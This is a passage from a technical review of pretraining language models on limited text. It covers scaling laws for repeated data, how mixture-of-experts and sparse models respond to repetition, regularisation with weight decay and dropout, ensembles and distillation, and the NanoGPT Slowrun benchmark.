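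The new law also becomes unreliable at large compute budgets. Following it means training ever larger models for fewer epochs as compute grows, and in a second set of runs with the same standard weight decay, these models eventually did worse than smaller ones. On 250 million tokens, a 700-million-parameter model trained for five epochs reached a perplexity of 22.91, while the recommended model for twice the compute, with 3 billion parameters and two epochs, reached 23.13. On 500 million tokens, the recommended model for 3 × 10^19 operations had 5 billion parameters and a perplexity of 18.16, worse than the 17.73 of the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the table. The two recommended models are six to ten times larger than any in the repeated runs used to estimate the penalty, and all sizes used the same learning rate, which may not have suited the largest. Even with the right model size and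 number of epochs, additional compute soon stopped helping.

*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) supports the general direction of the advice. It fits a law of Muennighoff's type to a separate set of 500 runs, and also finds that, for ordinary models, epochs lose their value faster than parameters and the best use of extra compute shifts towards larger models. But like the Chinchilla rule, the advice leaves out the cost of running the model after training.

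### Scarce text costs a large model more

The penalty N/U implies that shrinking the corpus hurts a large model more than a small one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same thing using a different method in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens. They searched for the best number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each of the 20 combinations, so their results show how well each model can perform on each corpus when training is well tuned.

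The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, so it predicts that moving from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, larger models gained more. This makes sense, because a model too small to learn what is in 100 million tokens gains little from 400 million.

Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a law, called SoftQ, that puts both shortages inside one bracket:

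L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

It builds on the idea that predicting text takes many separate skills, a few needed constantly and most needed rarely. The number of skills a model can learn depends on how many parameters it has and how much text it is trained on. If the model is very small, A/N^ρ dominates the bracket and more text barely changes the loss. If the corpus is very small, the other term dominates and more parameters barely help. The constant ρ determines how sharp the transition is between these two limits.

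SoftQ has five constants, the same number as the Chinchilla law, but fits much better. Xu and colleagues fitted the laws to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the five runs with 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, against 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for Muennighoff's. SoftQ also fitted the results of Kim and colleagues best, with an error of 0.008 against 0.040 for the Chinchilla law.

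SoftQ is much less reliable far outside that range. For a model of unlimited size, the fitted formula becomes 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, with U in billions of tokens. At a trillion tokens this gives a loss of 1.25, far below the 1.82 that the corrected Chinchilla law treats as impossible to remove. The two laws use different text and tokenisation, so their floors aren't strictly comparable, but a fourfold range of corpus sizes is too narrow to determine a floor. SoftQ also has no variable for the number of epochs. It can estimate the benefit of more text or a larger model after tuning, but the developer still has to find the right number of epochs by experiment or with a law like Lovelace's.

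### Do larger corpora tolerate more repetition?

Muennighoff's formula predicts that four epochs on a corpus are as useful as one epoch on 3.7 times as many unique tokens, whether the corpus has a million tokens or a trillion. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that repetition should be more useful on larger corpora. They analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, because the effect of repeated training can be calculated for such models.

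The argument goes as follows. Suppose the training examples contain some random noise and the learning rate stays constant during training.

1. After one pass over U examples, at the best learning rate, the avoidable error is proportional to log(U)/U.
2. After many passes, the error approaches a limit proportional to 1/U. This part comes from the noise in the examples themselves, and repeating them can't remove it.
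3. Repetition can therefore reduce the error by a factor proportional to log(U) at most. As long as the number of epochs is well below log(U), each epoch is worth about as much as fresh data, and once it is well above log(U), more epochs achieve nothing.

The useful number of epochs grows with log(U), so a larger dataset can usefully be repeated more times. Yan and colleagues also studied a case closer to language, with no noise but many features that occur very rarely. In that case, the limit comes from features that never appear in the sample, and the useful number of epochs grows as a power of U, which is faster than log(U).

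Yan and colleagues point out that their logarithmic result depends on the constant learning rate. If the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does for language models, a single pass already comes within a constant factor of the limit, and the advantage of larger datasets in the first case may disappear.

Their main experiment with a language model also kept the learning rate constant. They trained a 300-million-parameter model for 100 epochs on corpora of 200 million to 2 billion tokens and compared it with a run on 200 billion fresh tokens. They found that repeated text was worth only 75% as much as the same amount of fresh text after about 0.80 log(U) + 5.21 epochs, where U is the corpus size in billions of tokens. If the logarithm is natural, as in their theory, this is about 4 epochs for the smallest corpus and 6 for the largest. Muennighoff's formula gives about 11 epochs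 for any corpus.

The useful number of epochs increased, but only by about two for a corpus ten times larger. Because the model stayed the same size, the larger corpora also had fewer parameters per unique token, which reduces overfitting under Lovelace's law too. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of corpus size from the effect of that ratio. With the constants from Lovelace and colleagues, doubling the corpus for a fixed model raises the best number of epochs by about a third, while doubling the model lowers it by almost 40%. If both double, the best number falls by nearly a fifth. The same model can probably be trained for more epochs on a larger corpus. But developers who get more text usually train a larger model as well, and no experiment here shows that they could then repeat the text more often.

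### Repetition in sparse models

The laws so far describe dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many times more parameters than it uses for any one token, and the extra parameters improve it without adding much computation.

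Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that mixtures of experts tolerate less repetition than dense models. They trained both kinds with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters; the largest mixture had 8.5 billion parameters in total. Every run processed about 20 tokens per active parameter, but the number of unique tokens varied, so a run that used its text 32 times had a thirty-second as many unique tokens as a run that used it once. Dense models with 80 million parameters could be trained on the same text about eight times with little harm. The performance of mixtures with the same number of active parameters began to decline at four. They were still better than the dense models at 16 repeats, but worse at 32.

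How strongly a model responds to repetition seems to depend more on its total parameters than on its active ones. A dense model with 200 million parameters responded about as strongly as mixture-of-experts models with 80 million active parameters and 158 or 244 million in total. The pattern was similar for web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, and it barely changed when Jha and colleagues trained the 80-million-parameter models on four times as many tokens.

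One possible reason is that each expert sees the same small part of the corpus again and again. Between 5% and 10% of the way through training, 60% of test tokens kept the same main expert, and by the end the figure was above 95%. Repetition also made the experts harder to replace. In mixtures with 128 experts, 32 repeats more than doubled the increase in loss from removing one expert, while with 16 experts the increase grew by only a tenth. Jha and colleagues concluded from tests with dropout that what the experts learn matters more than the fixed routing. With strong dropout or random masking of the experts' outputs, mixtures beat dense models even at 64 repeats, though neither method matched fresh text.

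In the same experiments, with the total amount of training fixed, validation loss rose with the number of repeats up to a certain point, often in the hundreds or below, and then fell again. Neither Muennighoff's nor Lovelace's law covers this reversal, so the penalty formula shouldn't be extended to extreme repetition. The reversal has little practical use, because even then it stayed well above the loss from training on fresh text.

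A different kind of sparsity had the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues studied dynamic sparse training, which keeps a fixed share of the weights at zero but regularly removes the smallest remaining weights and activates others at random. Using Muennighoff's formula, they found an R* of 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 when half the weights were zero. At those values, 16 epochs would be worth as much as one epoch on 5.3 times as much unique text for the dense model, and 7.1 times as much for the sparse one.

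Sparsity changes how a developer should divide compute between parameters and epochs. With 1.3 billion unique tokens and about 10^20 operations, the best dense model had roughly 2 billion parameters and trained for 8 epochs. At 50% sparsity, the best choice was about 1 billion non-zero parameters and 12 epochs. Wu and colleagues estimate that sparse models could match the best dense loss with about an eighth of the training compute, but this counts only operations on non-zero weights, and current hardware rarely achieves that saving. Like Muennighoff's law, theirs can't represent a loss that rises with more epochs.

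The two results may be compatible, because the methods treat unused weights differently. A mixture of experts keeps all its parameters throughout training and can use them to memorise text, even if each token activates only a few. In dynamic sparse training, a weight loses whatever it had stored when the procedure removes it, and the finished model has only its non-zero weights. Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit to spreading the updates over a larger pool of weights. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper compared the two kinds of sparsity on the same repeated text.

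## Does stronger regularisation prevent overfitting?

The scaling laws for repeated text come mostly from runs with a weight decay of 0.1, the value used for GPT-3, when fresh text was plentiful. A model that reads the same corpus eight or sixteen times has far more opportunity to memorise it. Kim and colleagues therefore tested how much of the damage from repetition a developer can avoid by retuning the weight decay for each model and corpus.

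### Where the standard recipe stalls

Kim and colleagues wanted to imitate a developer who has plenty of computing power but can't get more text. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of filtered web text. The Chinchilla rule would pair that much text with a model of 10 million parameters, so the largest model is 140 times too big by that standard.

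For the baseline, they searched for the best learning rate and number of epochs at each model size but left the weight decay at 0.1. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the validation loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 600-million one. When they trained every model for four epochs, the training loss fell as the models got larger but the validation loss rose, which suggests overfitting.

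The deterioration is small, though. The two largest models stayed within about 0.02 of each other at every corpus size tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens, with the smaller of the two ahead each time. The largest model also had an unusual shape, with 16 layers compared with 24 in the 600-million-parameter model. The experiments clearly show that the standard recipe stops benefiting from size, but they are weaker evidence that larger models get worse.

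### Tuning weight decay for each model

Kim and colleagues then tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weight decay together. Trying every combination would have cost too much, so they started from a guess and trained its neighbours, which differed in one setting by one step (for example, twice the weight decay or half the epochs). They moved to the best neighbour and repeated this until no neighbour was better. The search gave these values:

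| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay | Share of an unsupported weight left after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 15% |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 2% |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 8% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 8% |

The last column, calculated from the other settings, gives the share of a weight that remains after 800 training steps if no other text reinforces it and the learning rate is at its peak. Each epoch took 800 steps and the text came in the same order every time, so this is the gap between two readings of the same passage. In the best 300-million-parameter run with the standard weight decay of 0.1, the share was 92%, so a weight that encodes a coincidence from a single passage could grow from one epoch to the next. With the tuned setting, such a weight mostly fades before the model reads the passage again.

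With strong weight decay, the loss falls slowly for most of training, then drops quickly near the end and finishes below the loss with weak decay. A developer who compared the two runs halfway through would therefore pick the wrong one. One likely reason for the late drop is that the learning rate declines to zero during training, so weight decay shrinks the weights less and less.

Settings tuned on a small model did not work for larger ones. When Kim and colleagues used the 150-million-parameter model's weight decay of 0.8 for every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew. Using its 16 epochs for every size made the improvement level off sooner. The best weight decay rose with model size and fell with corpus size. It stayed near 0.8 when both grew together at about three parameters for every four tokens, which may spare developers some tuning on larger corpora.

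### Comparing recipes by their limits

With these settings, the validation loss fell at every step up in model size. Kim and colleagues fitted the four results with

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Since the exponent is close to 1, doubling the model halves its distance from 3.43. In the Chinchilla law, doubling the model removes only about a fifth of the corresponding term. The distance is about 0.08 for 600 million parameters and 0.04 for 1.4 billion, so according to the fit even an infinitely large model would gain only another 0.04. Regularisation makes large models usable on a small corpus, but more size soon stops helping.

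Kim and colleagues judge the whole recipe by its asymptote, the constant 3.43. Researchers normally compare recipes at equal compute, which suits a developer whose compute is limited. If text is the only limit, the better recipe is the one that can reach the lowest loss on the corpus with any amount of compute, even if it does worse on small models. The standard recipe has no such asymptote because its loss eventually rises with model size, so its figure of 3.75 is the best result from an actual model.

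The comparison is therefore between an extrapolated result for the new recipe and a measured one for the old. The extrapolation is fragile because it fits a formula with three free constants to only four points, and the paper advises treating its asymptotes as rough estimates. But the extrapolation has little effect here, because the multiplier only falls from 2.29 to 2.09 when the best trained model replaces the asymptote. That model has 1.4 billion parameters and took nearly five times as much training compute as the best standard one.

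The gains on tests of knowledge are less consistent. Kim and colleagues used three multiple-choice benchmarks on everyday physics and school science. With tuned weight decay, average accuracy was 60.0% for the 600-million-parameter model and 60.7% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a difference no larger than the statistical error. Overfitting took about twice as many epochs to appear on the benchmarks as in the validation loss.

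Xu and colleagues found a larger effect on half as much text. They trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens and got a loss of 3.88 with a weight decay of 0.1 and a tuned number of epochs. Tuning weight decay and the learning rate as well lowered the loss to 3.42. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 3.35 on the same corpus, so here too, well-regularised models kept improving with size.

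### Why tuning should remove the bump

Theory gives a reason to expect this. In many kinds of machine learning, the error on new data falls as the model grows, rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. This is called double descent. It can also happen when the dataset grows and the model's size stays fixed, so that adding data temporarily makes the model worse.

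*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) analyses the effect in linear regression. In its example, the model has 500 inputs with one weight each, and the answers contain random noise. With about 500 training examples, the weights can only just fit all the answers, including the noise. Some combinations of inputs hardly vary among the examples, so a little noise in the answers produces huge errors in the corresponding weights.

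Let γ² measure how much the training inputs vary in one direction, and let σ² be the variance of the noise. Without regularisation, noise adds σ²/γ² to the expected error in that direction. In the example σ² is 0.25, so noise adds 25 in a direction where γ² = 0.01. By comparison, a model that predicted zero for everything would have an avoidable error of only 1.

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error, as classical weight decay does. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the best λ in this example is 125 and that each direction then contributes

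σ²/(γ² + 125)

to the expected error. The same direction now adds only 0.002. An extra training example can raise the values of γ² but never lower them, so every term shrinks or stays the same and the peak disappears. The authors prove a similar result for model size. In a setting where smaller models see only a random projection of the inputs, a larger model with the best λ is never worse on average.

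The proofs assume inputs that vary equally in all directions and follow a normal distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues also constructed a case, with other inputs and uneven noise, in which more data hurts even with the best λ. So the theorem doesn't guarantee anything for language models, although they saw the same smoothing in convolutional networks. The results of Kim and colleagues fit the theory well in one respect, because improvement was steady only when they tuned weight decay for each size. A strong but fixed value of 0.8 still gave an uneven curve. However, they never observed the second descent in the standard recipe, so their experiment shows at most the start of the bump.

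### When strong weight decay starts to win

Strong weight decay has a drawback, because it also limits weights that encode real patterns. Lovelace and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off by training similar sets of models with four values of weight decay and fitting their scaling law to each set. The table shows the overfitting coefficient P, the loss floor E fitted to single-epoch runs, and the compute at which the fitted law predicts that each value will begin to achieve lower loss than the one above it.

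| Weight decay | P | E | 100 million tokens | 200 million tokens | 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 | | | |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 9.0 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^18 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 | 3.0 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^19 | not in the range studied |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts P by about 70%, but it also raises the loss of models trained for a single epoch. It lowers the loss only when the developer has enough compute to repeat the text many times or train a large model on it. For 250 million tokens, the law predicts that 1.0 becomes better than 0.1 above 3.2 × 10^18 operations, enough to train a 350-million-parameter model for six epochs. That is about 170 times the compute for one pass with a Chinchilla-sized model.

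To check this, Lovelace and colleagues used the law to choose a model for each setting and trained it. At 3 × 10^18 operations, close to the crossover, perplexity was 23.38 with weak decay and 22.93 with strong decay. At 10^19 operations, it was 23.13 with weak decay and 20.34 with strong decay. The strong-decay run at 10^19 operations trained a 1-billion-parameter model for six epochs, and the extra compute still clearly lowered perplexity. On 500 million tokens, weak decay was slightly ahead at 10^19 operations (18.52 against 18.75) but well behind at 3 × 10^19 (18.16 against 16.63).

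The weight decay values in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because the shrinkage per step also depends on the learning rate. Lovelace and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 throughout. At that rate, with a weight decay of 1.0, a weight that the gradient doesn't reinforce would keep more than half its value after one epoch on 200 million tokens, compared with 2 to 15% under the settings of Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also found that stronger decay works best with a higher learning rate, so keeping the learning rate fixed probably made strong decay look somewhat less effective than it could have been.

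Even for single-epoch training, a weight decay of 0.1 isn't always best. Han and colleagues found that the optimum was higher at 20 tokens per parameter than at larger ratios. Kim and colleagues' results fit this trend, since their largest model had only one unique token for every seven parameters and did best at 3.2. The trend may also explain why *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* reports no benefit from weight decay in a single epoch at 96 tokens per parameter. A developer with hundreds of unique tokens per parameter has little reason to copy the high values.

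### Dropout on repeated text

Liu and colleagues advised against dropout only for single-epoch pretraining. They kept it when adapting their models to question answering, because that stage ran for more than one epoch. Two years earlier, *To Repeat or Not To Repeat (2023)* examined why models get worse when trained for many epochs and tried existing remedies. It also found that a mixture of experts can be used to predict the behaviour of a dense model that needs more compute, which could reduce the compute needed to tune such remedies.

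In a more detailed test, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a 600-million-parameter autoregressive model on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. With a weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, the validation loss began to rise after about 28 epochs, and scores on language benchmarks began to decline after about 84.

The effect of dropout depended on where they applied it. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Dropping 10% of the attention weights stopped the validation loss from rising but barely improved the benchmark scores. Dropout of 10% or 30% in the feed-forward part improved both, while 50% was too much. Gao and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay without dropout:

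| Setting | Average of six benchmarks | LAMBADA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 | 46.8% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| 10% feed-forward dropout | 51.3% | 56.6% | 50.2% |

Dropout did best on average, but most of its lead over weight decay comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On the other five benchmarks the two methods are only half a point apart. The comparison also favours dropout because results were still improving at 0.5, the highest weight decay tried. With this learning rate and batch size, a weight decay of 0.5 removes only about 5% of an unsupported weight per epoch, far less than Kim and colleagues' tuned values remove.

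So dropout can reduce overfitting in repeated pretraining, as it also did in the mixtures of experts that Jha and colleagues trained. We don't yet know whether it adds anything to well-tuned weight decay. Kim and colleagues expect it would, but they didn't try it. Both methods weaken memorised details, so their gains may overlap, much as averaging helped less when combined with dropout in the Penn Treebank experiments.

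### Continued pretraining

Strong weight decay did not help Kim and colleagues in continued pretraining, where developers train an existing model further to add specialised knowledge. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Smaller batches raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 30.6% to 34.5%, and training for four epochs instead of one raised it to 35.8%. Stronger weight decay brought no further gain, so they left it at 0.1.

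The ratio of parameters to new tokens can't explain this, because it was about the same for the 150-million-parameter model trained from scratch, which did best with a weight decay of 0.8. A more likely explanation is that training started from an existing model. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero rather than towards its value in that model, so it can erase what the model learned from its original corpus. The 4 billion tokens of mathematics contain too little of that material to restore it.

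## What do ensembles and distillation add?

Kim and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large model with well-tuned weight decay, trained on 200 million tokens, would still have a loss of 3.43. A developer with spare computing power can instead train several models on the same text and average their predictions, as Zaremba and his coauthors did on the Penn Treebank.

### Averaging several models

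The members of an ensemble share the same size, settings and text. They differ in their random starting parameters and in the order in which they read the corpus. For every possible next token, a language model computes a score called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the probabilities. Kim and colleagues average the logits of K models before this last step, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the models' probabilities and rescaling. It follows that

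loss of the ensemble = average loss of its members − disagreement

The disagreement is zero if all members give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose the next word is "airport", and one model gives it 1% and another 25%. Their losses are 4.61 and 1.39, or 3.00 on average. If we treat all other words as one outcome, the geometric means are 5% for "airport" and 86% for everything else. Rescaling these to add up to 100% raises the 5% to 5.5%, so the ensemble's loss is 2.90. An ensemble's loss can't be higher than its members' average loss, and it is lowest when the members are good but make different mistakes.

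Ensemble members trained from different starting parameters, with the text in different orders, are almost equally good. In five runs of a 300-million-parameter model, the losses had a standard deviation of only 0.008. Averaging the members' outputs still helps a lot because they make different errors. Varying only the starting parameters or only the order of the text gives most of the benefit, and varying the order helps slightly more.

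The best single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57. As Kim and colleagues added models of this size to an ensemble, the gap between its loss and the limit it was approaching shrank roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of models. This matches the variance formula for averaging. The limit was 3.34, compared with 3.43 for a single model as its size increases. By the 1/K rule, an ensemble of two 300-million-parameter models reaches about 3.46, while the fitted curve for single models gives 3.51 for one model with 600 million parameters. An ensemble of three beats the single-model limit of 3.43. The members have to be large enough, however, since ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a limit above 3.43.

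These members used the best settings for a single model, but other settings work better for an ensemble. Doubling the number of epochs and halving the weight decay lowers the ensemble's asymptote to 3.27, even though each member overfits slightly and its own loss rises to 3.71. The table shows both cases, with the middle rows calculated from the 1/K rule.

| Number of 300-million-parameter models | Settings best for one model | Settings best for many models |
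|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 8 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| Unlimited | 3.34 | 3.27 |

For eight overfitted members, Kim and colleagues measured 3.32, close to the calculated value. Each member is 0.14 worse than before, but disagreement among the eight improves the result by about 0.39 instead of 0.20. Weak regularisation lowers each model's bias and raises its variance, and averaging reduces the variance. The same adjustment worked best at every combination of model and corpus size tested except the 1.4-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens, which needed its full weight decay.

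The members of an ensemble have to train independently. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly to reduce the loss of their combined prediction, the ensemble was only 0.02 better than a single model. They therefore doubt that a mixture of experts, which also trains as one system, would bring the same benefit.

### Extrapolated and measured savings

An ensemble can grow by adding members or by using larger models, and Kim and colleagues extrapolated both without limit to get the 3.17 used to calculate the multiplier of 5.17. For each of four model sizes, they fitted a curve to ensembles of up to five members and took its asymptote. They then fitted a second curve to the four asymptotes to estimate what ensembles of infinitely large models would reach.

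The first step seems reliable, because fitting the curve to ensembles of up to four members gave nearly the same result as using up to eight. The second step fits three constants to four points that are themselves extrapolations, and nobody tested how much the resulting fit varies between runs.

The best ensemble they actually trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each and a multiplier of 3.75, which corresponds to a loss of about 3.26. The best single model had a multiplier of 2.09, so averaging increased the multiplier by a factor of about 1.8. On the three benchmarks of everyday physics and school science, the ensemble answered 64.4% of the questions correctly and the best single 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 60.7%, a difference several times the statistical error. An ensemble of five 300-million-parameter models, with about as many parameters in total as that single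 model, scored 63.0%.

### Why do independently trained models learn different things?

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers an explanation that Kim and colleagues apply to language models. It assumes that many examples contain several clues, or "views", each sufficient for the right answer.

Suppose a network has to tell cars from cats. In 80% of the car pictures both the wheels and the headlights are visible, in 10% only the wheels, and in 10% only the headlights. Training then goes as follows:

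1. Depending on its random start, the network first picks up one of the two features, say the wheels. It now classifies 90% of the training pictures of cars correctly.
2. Pictures that it classifies correctly with confidence barely affect the gradient any more. Too few pictures remain for it to learn about headlights.
3. The network memorises the remaining 10% from incidental details. It gets every training picture right but still fails on new pictures that show only headlights.

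Another network with a different random start may learn to recognise the headlights instead. An average of enough networks recognises both features. All the networks reach 100% accuracy on the training data and almost the same accuracy on new data, so their individual scores don't show that they have learned different features.

The theory also explains distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing model or ensemble (the teacher). The teacher's probabilities carry information that the labels lack. Suppose a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. The label is just "car", but an ensemble that detects all the features of cats also gives "cat" a small score. To reproduce that score, the student must learn to detect eyes, even if it already recognises cats by their ears.

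Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, under their assumptions, averaging networks reduces the error of a single network by about 98%, and that one student distilled from the average can match this. If the teacher is a single network the same size as the student, the error falls by about half. A single network misses about half of the examples that show only one feature. The student learns both the teacher's feature and the one its own random start leads it to learn, and both networks miss a given feature only about a quarter of the time.

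Their experiments show the same ranking but smaller gains. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a single network of one type had an accuracy of 71.7%. Averaging ten raised it to 76.9%, a student of all ten reached 73.7%, and a student of one reached 73.1%. Ten networks trained jointly reached 68.9%. Averaging ten students gave 75.6%, less than averaging the ten original networks, which suggests the students had all learned much the same features from their teacher.

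The proof covers a two-layer classifier trained on correctly labeled data, where each class has two features and either is enough to identify it. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) therefore treats the idea as a hypothesis about natural datasets, particularly for image classification. Text may have a similar structure, since the grammar of a sentence and the topic of its paragraph can each reveal a missing word. But Kim and colleagues didn't test whether their models had learned different features.

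Their results may be explainable without such a structure. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that averaging can lower the logarithmic loss just by reducing variance, even for models that predict at random and whose average is no more accurate. That improvement matters little in image classification, but logarithmic loss is the main score in pretraining. Both explanations fit the 1/K curve and the advantage of overfitted members. However, the higher benchmark accuracy shows that averaging improves the answers as well as the confidence assigned to them.

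### Compressing an ensemble into one model

Kim and colleagues used distillation to avoid the cost of running eight models for every token. Their student learned from text that the teacher had written instead of copying its probabilities:

1. They trained eight 300-million-parameter models on the 200 million tokens, with the settings that are best for an ensemble.
2. They had the models generate about 10 billion tokens of text without any prompt. Letting each member write separately gave a better student than generating from the averaged predictions.
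3. They trained a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of real and generated text, with nine batches of generated text for every batch of real text.

The student went through the real corpus 16 times and processed 33 billion tokens in total. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the eight models together and 3.57 for the best model of its own size trained only on real text. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. Its loss was also lower than the 3.43 estimated for an infinitely large single model. Calculated in the same way as the earlier multipliers, the student's data efficiency was about 2.8 times that of the standard recipe.

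The generated text apparently also provided some regularisation. The best weight decay for the student was 0.1, the usual value in pretraining, whereas a model of the same size trained only on the 200 million real tokens needed 1.6.

### How can a student beat its teacher?

In self-distillation, teacher and student have the same size and architecture. Kim and colleagues took a single 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71, had it generate text, and trained a new model on three parts generated text to one part real text. The student's loss was 3.43.

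This improvement is partly due to the choice of teacher, which was one of the deliberately overfitted ensemble members. But when the teacher was the best single model, with a loss of 3.57, the student's loss was almost the same as before, at 3.44. More training on the real text can't explain this gain, because that teacher's number of epochs had already been tuned.

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits a student trained only on text generated by its teacher. The teacher learned everything it has learned about language from the 200 million tokens, so generating text from it can't add information that was not in them. Kim and colleagues trained two students on 6.7 billion tokens each. The one trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, far worse than the teacher's, while the one trained on equal amounts of real and generated text reached 3.44.

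So the successful student has access to everything its teacher had, plus the teacher's predictions. Neither model extracts all the information in the corpus, because tuning the weight decay lowered the loss using the same 200 million tokens. The student only has to use the corpus better than its teacher did, which doesn't conflict with the theorem.

The generated text might help it do so for at least two reasons. In the theory of Allen-Zhu and Li, the student learns one set of features from its own random start and another from the teacher, so it works like an ensemble of two models. The generated text may also make the real corpus harder to memorise, because the student trains on a lot of other plausible text between repeats of the same passage. The return to a weight decay of 0.1 fits the second explanation, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two. Keeping real text in the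 mixture is still essential, because training only on model output can cause the degradation known as model collapse.

### Adding mathematics to an existing model

Kim and colleagues also tested ensembles in continued pretraining, using the Llama 3.2 3B model and the 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They compared the results with a run on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

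| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, standard settings | 30.6% |
| With smaller batches | 34.5% |
| With smaller batches and four epochs | 35.8% |
| Two such models averaged | 38.8% |
| Four such models averaged | 40.4% |
| Eight such models averaged | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, standard settings | 39.2% |

An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens beat one model trained on 73 billion, which the paper calls a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. Averaging the models accounts for 4.8 of the 10 points gained over the standard settings, and smaller batches and repetition account for the other 5.2.

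The run on 73 billion tokens had a tuned learning rate but kept the large batches and a single epoch. If smaller batches had helped it as much as they helped on 4 billion tokens, it would have scored about 43% and beaten the ensemble. They might help less on a larger corpus, but without a small-batch run on 73 billion tokens, the 17.5 figure comes from comparing a tuned recipe with a mostly untuned one. The ensemble's lead is also uneven, at 3.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but at most half a point on the other two benchmarks. Kim and colleagues left this comparison out of the main text of the conference version.

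Continued pretraining does have one practical advantage, because a developer can average the models' parameters instead of their predictions and get a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member of the ensemble. The parameter average of the eight models scored 41.3%, slightly better than the ensemble. For models trained from scratch, the parameter average scored close to chance on the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues suggest that models with separate random starts reach solutions too different to average, whereas models that begin as copies of Llama stay similar enough.

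### A public contest on 100 million tokens

In February 2026, the research lab Q Labs turned this setting into a public benchmark, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). It gives every participant the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest validation loss wins. The unlimited track's only restriction is a provisional ceiling of 64 Nvidia H100 chips for seven days. Other tracks allow eight chips for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours.

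Q Labs started by applying the findings of Kim and colleagues about regularisation. With too little regularisation, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did better than one with 2.7 billion, but with heavy weight decay the larger model did better. Q Labs also reports that adding dropout to weight decay helped, which the earlier experiments had left open, but gives no figures. The resulting 2.7-billion-parameter model used a weight decay of 1.6 and 10% dropout, and had a loss of 3.402.

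The next day, averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264. Participants then improved the architecture and trained each model for longer. Having each new model learn partly from the previous one lowered the loss further, from 3.166 to 3.126. By 23 April the record was 3.001, set by an ensemble that took 68 hours on 32 chips, roughly 350 times the chip-hours of the original model.

Much of the progress did not need an ensemble. In the one-hour track, a single model had reached 3.195 by 26 April, which accounted for about half of the total improvement. Changes to the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the documents contributed, as did averaging the parameters from different points in the same training run.

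### Many models from a few training runs

Training every ensemble member from scratch is wasteful because each one has to relearn basic grammar and common words. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) at Q Labs and Princeton collect many models from each run. They tested their method with a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the Slowrun corpus. The method has three parts.

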